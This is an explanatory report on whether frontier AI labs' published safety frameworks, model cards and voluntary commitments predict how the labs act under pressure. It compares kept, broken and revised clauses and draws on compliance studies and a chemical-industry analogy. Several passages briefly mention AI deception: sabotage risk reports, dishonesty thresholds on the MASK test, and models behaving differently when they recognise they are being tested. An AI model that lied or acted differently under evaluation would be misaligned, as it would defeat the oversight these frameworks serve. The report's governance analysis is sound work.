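# Can published lab safety documents predict how AI developers behave under pressure?

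## What do labs publish, and when does a document count as a forecast?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish rules for their own conduct. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) have together published hundreds of pages on how they test models for dangerous abilities, how they want the models to behave, and when they would restrict a model or stop work on it. They began doing this voluntarily, and a few legislatures have since turned parts of the practice into law. Such rules are easy to follow when a lab is under little pressure, and harder when a release date is near, a rival has just launched or something has gone wrong in public. Outsiders can test empirically how far the published documents help them predict what a lab will do at those times.

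### Three kinds of document

A model card, or system card, is a report that a lab publishes with a model, covering its test results, known risks and safeguards. Publishing one has become common practice, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026). In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that the models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) repeated this in its log of safety policy changes and added that the assessment had become more subjective than it would like.

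A behaviour specification is a published statement of how a developer wants its models to act. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to a rule in the Model Spec that prohibits the use of OpenAI's products to manipulate political views.

The Preparedness Framework is an example of the remaining kind of document, the frontier safety framework. In these, a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, if a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

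A model card describes one model as the lab found it, a behaviour specification describes how models ought to act, and a framework is about the lab itself. Most of the material for predicting a lab's behaviour is therefore in the frameworks, but some is elsewhere. At the launch of Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, which a reader could have predicted from that commitment.

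### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defines them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the lab must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs time to do so. His example is a model that could coach a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon. The lab may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who has them can remove the model's refusals. A lab that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

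OpenAI's framework has the whole chain in one place, and its rules on cyberattacks show how the parts connect.

OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

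OpenAI next runs automated evaluations on every covered model, having set in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it. They can follow up with a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (a deliberate search for weaknesses) or a laboratory study. The scores alone don't decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI wrote that the finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

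If the finding is High, OpenAI requires security controls, protections against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale use inside the company.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence on whether those safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and can do so without the panel. The board can reverse the decision.

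The last part is the fallback, which is what the lab does when it has no adequate safeguard. For a Critical model, the fallback is the halt.

OpenAI published this version in April 2025, and for more than a year outsiders had no chance to see the Critical branch in use. OpenAI then announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the first it had placed at that level in any category.

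### From one framework to twelve

The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind had a framework by September 2024.

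By then, governments had made the idea close to an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which makes the commitment checkable. The commitments still allow a company to change its approach over time, as long as it makes the change and its reasons public.

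Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had still published none some ten months after the deadline, according to METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

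METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve had a procedure for updating the policy, nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had all nine elements. xAI's had six, and lacked conditions for halting development and commitments on how thoroughly and how often to test. The documents have grown since, but reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

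### Promise, description, forecast

A single passage in a framework can contain a description, a promise and a forecast. In its section on Critical models, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no such model, which is a description that was true or false at the time. It also promised additional safeguards for such models during development, whether or not it ever releases them. Its statement that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level is a forecast.

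People judge promises, descriptions and forecasts by different standards, so the same statement can do well by one and badly by another. They judge a promise by whether the lab kept it, a description by whether it was accurate at the time, and a forecast only by whether someone who relied on it was right about what happened later.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late. Anthropic broke its promise, but the clause was still a very good forecast, because anyone who had used it to predict that testing would continue at about that pace would have been off by three days.

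In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. One can object that a promise means little if the company making it can rewrite it. But even if Anthropic broke no promise, a reader who used the 2025 text to predict the company's 2026 rules would have been wrong.

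GovAI, an AI governance research centre, defended the rewrite on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. This is partly an argument about forecasts. If the company would have broken the old commitments under pressure, they misled everyone who planned around them, and the weaker text may be more informative.

A statement can also be a usable forecast without being a promise. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after the rewrite took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A description of current practice can also support a forecast. OpenAI's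 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, explains how the company contains and monitors its models. To predict anything from that, a reader has to assume that OpenAI will continue these practices.

Labs write policies to steer their conduct rather than to predict it, but outsiders need some basis for their expectations, and a policy that steers conduct successfully will also be a good guide to it. Still, only some sentences in a policy count as forecasts. A sentence counts if the lab published it before the decision in question, it names an action that outsiders could observe, and some possible course of events would show it to be wrong. OpenAI's rule about halting development meets all three conditions, but its remark that Critical models call for "extreme caution" doesn't, because a lab could describe nearly any action as cautious.

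### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure matters because it can make a lab's interests conflict with its published rules. Without that conflict, a lab that means to follow a rule and one that doesn't will behave alike, so observers can't tell them apart. Pressure on AI labs has four main sources.

The pressure that labs write about most is from rivals and release dates. OpenAI's framework says that if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite of its own framework in similar terms, arguing that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

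The safeguard itself also takes money or computing power, or makes the model less useful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a serious, recurring burden for a company short of chips.

A public failure usually pushes a lab towards more caution than it had planned. Governments can push towards more caution or less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which gives them a stronger reason to follow it. OpenAI (2026) responded to this law and to European rules with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

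The sources often act together, so it is hard to tell which of them led a lab to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for new urgency about the company's safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical.

### Five outcomes

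An episode is a lab's documented decision to release, delay, restrict, roll back or revise something, which readers can compare with a text the lab had published earlier. An episode can have one of five outcomes for each relevant clause in that text. Most of the examples below involve Anthropic, largely because it has published an account of its own lapses.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
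| Kept | The condition arose and the lab did what it had written | Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 |
| Broken | The condition arose and the lab did something else | Anthropic's evaluations, three days late |
| Reinterpreted | The lab acted on a reading of the clause that outsiders could not have counted on | Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without revising its policy, though on one reading the text required a revision |
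| Revised before it was tested | The lab changed the clause before the condition arose | Anthropic's commitment to adequate safeguards regardless of what rivals do |
| Untestable | The condition never arose, outsiders cannot tell whether it did, or the wording fits any result | OpenAI's "extreme caution" |

Each code applies to a single clause, because a lab can keep one clause of a framework and break another in the same week. The codes don't measure how serious a breach is, so the three-day delay and a decision to release a dangerous model without safeguards would both count as broken. Many clauses will probably be untestable. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

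### What the document adds

A kept promise does not prove that the promise was informative. OpenAI undertook in its framework to publish the scope and results of its tests for major deployments. It had already been publishing system cards for its models, so an observer who had never opened the framework would have expected more of them. That expectation is the baseline forecast: what one would have predicted without the document, from past behaviour or commercial interest alone. The test of a document is whether reading it improves on the baseline. (How to put a number on the improvement is a matter of scoring rules, and needs more space.)

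By this test, the valuable clauses are those that point to something the baseline makes unlikely. Few people would predict from commercial interest alone that a lab will stop its largest planned training run. OpenAI paused its largest planned run in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and the company's framework had contained the word "halt" for sixteen months. But the Hugging Face incident was also widely known by then, and that news alone would have made a pause more likely. A fair test of the framework would compare the predictions of two people who have seen the same news, only one of whom has read the framework.

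Reading a lab's documents can also make a forecast worse. Suppose that in May 2024 a reader trusted the Seoul signatories and gave each of the sixteen companies a 90% chance of publishing a framework. Ten had done so by December 2025. The reader's Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and result, would be 0.31. Giving every company a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. If the documents IBM and Samsung published count as frameworks, the reader's score improves to 0.21, slightly better than the 50% forecast.

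## How much of a lab's decision can be read from the text?

Before a model has triggered any rule, an outsider can predict a lab's decision only from the wording of its framework and what they know about the company. To predict the decision from the wording, they need to find what event triggers the rule, who judges whether it has happened, what action must follow, and any exceptions. If the framework leaves out one of these, they have to guess it from what they know about the company.

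### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

The most detailed attempt to grade the wording comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had compared, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who is responsible.

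Each score runs from 0%, where the company never mentions the practice, to 100%. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept. The graders gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two more checked them all for consistency, and the team published the quotation and reasoning behind each score.

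| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

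Anthropic came first and Cohere, at 8%, last. The bottom row is for an imaginary company that copies the best wording any of the twelve has used on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. (G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the graders disclose.)

Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it "difficult to predict company decisions". The overall scores are only a rough guide to how predictable a company is, because many of the criteria, such as whether it has a healthy risk culture, have little to do with forecasting its decisions. A few individual criteria are more useful. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But eight scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and none scored above 50% for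 committing to pause if safeguards fall short. So a reader can often work out the procedure a company will follow, such as which report goes to which executive, but can much less often predict what the company will decide.

The pausing criterion also shows how much the results depend on what reviewers count. METR, which recorded only whether each framework had a given element, found no conditions for halting development in xAI's. But Stelling and colleagues put xAI in their top four on pausing, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They probably disagree because xAI wrote about shutting down a system that is already running, which reviewers may or may not count as a pause.

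A larger caveat, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored texts rather than conduct. Their method underrates a lab that has strong internal practices but writes little about them, and it overrates a lab that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Outsiders can't tell these labs apart without independent audits. The graders also checked whether a company had committed to a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch anything. The Anthropic policy they graded, from May 2025, has since been replaced by the company.

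Another scorecard suggests that the caveat matters. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also assesses things other than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### Where the wording runs out

Most companies keep open the choice of whether to pause. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying its work in certain scenarios and says that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". In the framework it updated on 30 December, xAI (2025) says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it determines that leaving the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. xAI would have to judge whether the increase is material, whether it is unjustified, and whether to act. An outsider who knew the first two judgements still couldn't deduce the third.

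Before a rule can predict a lab's decision, readers have to be able to tell when it applies, and vague thresholds make that difficult. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is clear enough, but the wording doesn't settle how much assistance is "meaningful". If a trial found that novices completed 30% of a set of laboratory tasks with the model and 20% without it, two experts could disagree about whether OpenAI should treat the model as High. The equivalent thresholds in METR's comparison have the same problem. Anthropic wrote of a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training, and Microsoft wrote of "meaningful uplift".

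A threshold that includes numbers can still leave much of the decision to the lab's judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical. One way for a model to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its previous rate, meaning two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two years of progress in one would then be a gain of about 81 times. But Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, and that even greater acceleration is likely to follow. Outsiders lack the company's internal measurements and cannot make that judgement for it. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026, it said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

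A lab can also postpone specifying its safeguards. OpenAI's halt for Critical models, for example, lasts only "until we have specified safeguards" that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had described its security controls for High models in some detail, but not those for Critical models. A reader could therefore predict a halt but not how long it would last, because OpenAI would be writing the condition for ending it. Read literally, the rule allows work to resume once the safeguards are specified, even if they have not been implemented. But OpenAI sets a stronger condition elsewhere in the framework, where it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

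The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. By then, Constantin reported, the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework. When the 2025 version was new, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, made a similar complaint. It called the new version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that OpenAI had hardly said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

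Some frameworks don't identify who decides. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. Stelling and colleagues noted that version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI assigns responsibility to "risk owners" without naming any person or post. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the company's risk report. A framework that names the decision-makers lets a forecaster look up what they have said and done before, although it doesn't reveal what they will decide. It also makes a skipped approval a breach that somebody could report.

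Clauses that depend on rivals are the hardest to use, because the reader has to forecast several companies at once. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model above its automated-research threshold, has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

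The promise about being in the lead is firm, but a reader could still think a delay under it is unlikely. Suppose the reader sees a 50% chance that Anthropic builds such a model within a year, a 20% chance that it then has clear evidence of a lead, and a 90% chance that it then has to delay and does. The chance of a delay is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 9%. It is low because of the state of the competition, which nobody can learn from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

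Stelling and colleagues also worry that if each lab measures itself against the others, one lab that lowers its standards will reduce what is expected of all of them. For the same reason, a forecaster who misjudges one lab's safeguards may also misjudge the labs that respond to it.

### A testable clause and an untestable one

xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit on how dishonest a model could be and still be deployed. The limit uses MASK, a published test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In the December 2025 wording, the criterion for deployment is "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2".

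xAI would break this rule if it released a model that scored 50% or more. Outsiders with access to the model can run the test themselves rather than rely on the company's score, though they might get a different result. xAI uses a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message) to tell its models not to deceive, and a tester who leaves it out may find more lying. If xAI measured 48% and an outside group measured 52%, they could disagree about whether xAI had broken the rule, but their disagreement would be about a measured score.

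A careful reader might put the chance that xAI would knowingly release a model that scored above the limit on MASK, an honesty test, at 25%. The limit read alone suggests a chance close to zero, but xAI describes MASK as one of several benchmarks that it "may use", reserves the right to revise the list, and writes that for some releases the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It also faces ordinary commercial pressure. If there were no limit, the same reader might have said 90%, because a poor honesty score would give a company little commercial reason to hold a model back. Both figures are guesses, and someone else could defend 10% or 40% instead of 25%. But the reader's forecast is much lower because of the limit, and a release could show that it moved in the wrong direction.

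Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside its listed scenarios. It can keep this commitment without pausing, since it may have strongly considered a pause and decided against it. Only internal evidence, such as a leaked record showing that nobody raised the option, could show a breach. A careful reader should therefore put the chance of a visible breach near zero, but this estimate doesn't help predict whether Anthropic would pause. A reader who started with a 10% chance of a pause might go up to 12% because the company has at least thought about it. A much larger increase would be hard to justify. The statement does, however, supplement firmer promises in the same appendix.

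The same questions can be put to other clauses.

| Clause | What sets it off | What outsiders could see | Where there is room for judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | The calendar | A report, or a missed date | Redactions |
| xAI deploys only models below 50% dishonesty on MASK | A score on a published test | A release despite a higher score | Benefits may outweigh a benchmark's risks |
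| xAI deploys only models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | A score on xAI's internal test | The release, but the score only if xAI shares it | As above |
| OpenAI halts development of a Critical model | OpenAI's own finding | Whatever OpenAI announces | OpenAI specifies the safeguards that end the halt |
| Anthropic delays if it has a clear lead | Anthropic's view of its own model and its rivals | Very little | What counts as clear evidence |
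| Anthropic strongly considers pausing in other cases | Any serious concern | Nothing, unless there is a leak | The whole clause |

The firmest clause in the table is about publishing a document, which is fairly typical. Even in clauses like this, a precise deadline can depend on a private judgement. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but only Anthropic knows when it has made that determination.

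A clause can be easy to test and still be weak. A model that gave dishonest answers in 49 of every 100 cases would pass xAI's rule, though few people would call it honest. xAI wrote one of the easiest sentences to check, but it tied with Nvidia for eighth of the twelve in the SaferAI study and had the lowest score for treating risks.

### The case for flexible wording

Labs can reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to write precise rules well. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it has found that a list of required controls for future models is "overly rigid". In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft says that thresholds set in words rather than numbers "offer important flexibility" while the field is young. A fixed number can also mislead. xAI acknowledges that a model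 may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so a model could pass MASK and still lie to its users. A lab that is free to consider more than the score might make the safer decision.

The three-month evaluation schedule in Anthropic's original policy allows a direct check on this argument. The company overran it by only three days. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the schedule, explaining in the policy's change log that the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. This explanation is plausible, though it should be discounted a little because the looser schedule also meant less work. If the explanation is right, the old clause predicted Anthropic's behaviour very well but was a poor way to run a testing programme.

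The new schedule called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms), or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements from later training. This may well track the risk better than a calendar does, but it makes the assessments much harder for an outsider to predict, since the company doesn't announce either quantity as it goes along. Flexibility can thus make a lab safer while making its documents less useful for forecasting.

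Readers may also learn little about a lab from flexible wording. A cautious lab and a reckless one could both promise to "strongly consider" a pause without changing any of their plans. If both are equally likely to write that sentence, it isn't evidence of which kind of lab wrote it. But a lab would find it awkward to publish a numerical limit it expects to exceed, so xAI's publication of the MASK limit is at least weak evidence that the company expected its models to stay below it.

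Stelling and colleagues are fairly neutral on flexibility. They distinguish frameworks that help a company learn how to manage risk from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and they find that current ones suit the first purpose better. They also cite the 54% composite as a sign that firmer wording is already feasible, but they acknowledge a weakness in that argument. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five they class as leading developers, and a company can promise more easily when it is unlikely to build a dangerous model soon.

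Because testing is immature, companies have good reason to keep capability thresholds vague, and perhaps to leave safeguards until later. But they don't need better tests to name the people who make decisions, as banks and nuclear operators have long done. The composite company scores highest on governance, at 75%, and its gap to the median is also widest there. Google DeepMind had already named its councils once, so immature science can hardly explain why it later removed the names.

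A lab can give outsiders some information about how it will decide without binding itself to a rigid rule. OpenAI already combines preset test scores with the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, but it doesn't list the scores in its framework. If it published them before each round of tests, outsiders would know which results to watch for. The group could still overrule the scores, and outsiders could count how often it did.

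## How often are voluntary promises kept, in AI and in other industries?

A forecaster who can't predict a lab's decision from its framework can start from a base rate, which is the share of similar promises that similar companies have kept. For AI companies, the available figures range from under 40% to about 80%, depending on which companies and promises the researchers counted and what they accepted as evidence. Other industries have longer records, and in one of them researchers could compare companies that made a promise with competitors that didn't.

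### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen. The signatories agreed to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are, research risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

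Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. For each company and indicator, they searched what the company had published up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point if they found enough evidence. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

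The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), while Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores. The other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores varied even more between promises. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, which they have to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Model-weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and eleven companies scored nothing on it. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists work out at 17%, the figure in the abstract.)

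### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights very well, say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, and score zero. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they may have had little to guard.

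Most zeros on weight security therefore fall under "untestable" among the five outcome codes. A zero on public reporting is closer to "broken", because the promise was to publish. OpenAI got two of these zeros, for reporting its models' limitations and the uses they are suited to. That is surprising for a company that publishes system cards, and it suggests that some zeros depend on how strict the graders were. Two of the graders scored every item separately and agreed on 76% before the whole team settled the rest. If each had given points at random to about half of the items, they would have agreed on about 50%.

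This makes 53% hard to use as a base rate. Suppose companies publish evidence for 70% of the promises they keep. A score of 53% would then mean they had kept about 76% of all their promises. If they publish evidence for only 60%, they would have kept about 88%. Nobody outside the companies knows the right correction, and it probably differs between promises.

The 53% could also be too high, because some points were easy to get. Half of the sixteen companies don't develop audio or image models, but they could still get full marks for labelling the output of such models. The average for that commitment was 92%, and without it the overall average falls to about 47%. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The graders deliberately gave credit for a constructive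 step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it.

The average for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the labs that matter most here, is 80%. This is best read as the share of promised practices for which a leading lab could point to some public sign of action. Many of those practices might have existed without the commitments, and the study has no comparison group for estimating how many.

### Two other scorecards

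The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to test because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a known date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked the sixteen original signatories just after the February 2025 deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, which puts the success rate at 6 in 16, or 38%.

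In December 2025, METR counted ten frameworks among the same sixteen companies, or 63%. This rate differs from the Midas Project's partly because companies had ten more months and partly because METR counted frameworks, whereas the Midas Project required every promised component. Forecasters need to distinguish between these outcomes, because the base rate for publishing something a company calls a framework is much higher than the base rate for doing everything it signed up to.

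The rate for leading developers is higher still. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index covered nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. Five of the seven had published frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise to publish one hardly tested them. The index also records how far each company has implemented its framework. It lists Anthropic's as substantially implemented, but based on the company's own survey response.

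The Midas Project also gave letter grades, including six Fs and none higher than Anthropic's B-. The grades partly reflect the quality of companies' frameworks, since the group criticised vague risk thresholds even in published ones, so they can't be used as rates of promise-keeping. The AI Safety Index's grades are even less suitable for that.

For the index, seven outside experts graded companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI got an F.

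Nearly all of the 37 indicators concern how good a company's practices are, whether or not it ever promised them. A company that kept every one of a few feeble promises would do badly, and one that promised nothing but tested its models superbly could do well. An index score of 2.66 doesn't imply any particular chance that Anthropic will keep its next commitment. (SaferAI's percentages, which grade the wording of frameworks, don't imply one either.)

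The index itself relies on what companies disclose. Its compilers can't verify this information and have to assume that official reports are truthful. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, and some of that fall may be due to the missing response rather than worse conduct.

Still, the reviewers judged that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is an expert impression rather than a count of promises, but the reviewers had a large file of evidence to draw on.

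### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry faced a similar problem in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

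The programme resembled today's frontier safety frameworks in several ways. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, in a report signed by the chief executive. No outside party had to verify the reports. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when researchers studied the programme.

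In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that US law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated each facility's expected emissions for each year from its size and type, and tracked how the gap between its actual and expected emissions changed.

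Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members reduced their pollution relative to the rest of the industry more slowly than non-members did. This difference was not significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were so cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped its members improve faster.

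The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions nearly halved over the same decade. In 1990, someone could have correctly predicted from the industry's general trend that Responsible Care members would pollute less, without reading the programme's codes. A simple count of kept promises would still treat the programme as a success. If anything, knowing that a firm belonged would have been a reason to expect slower progress.

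One objection is that firms chose whether to join. If companies that would find it hard to cut pollution joined to learn from the others, members would look bad even if the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A firm joins with all its plants at once. If local regulators force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. By using such differences, they could compare similar plants inside and outside the programme. (This works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.)

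They found no evidence that membership reduced pollution intensity. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants, a difference about as large as the average plant's yearly reduction.

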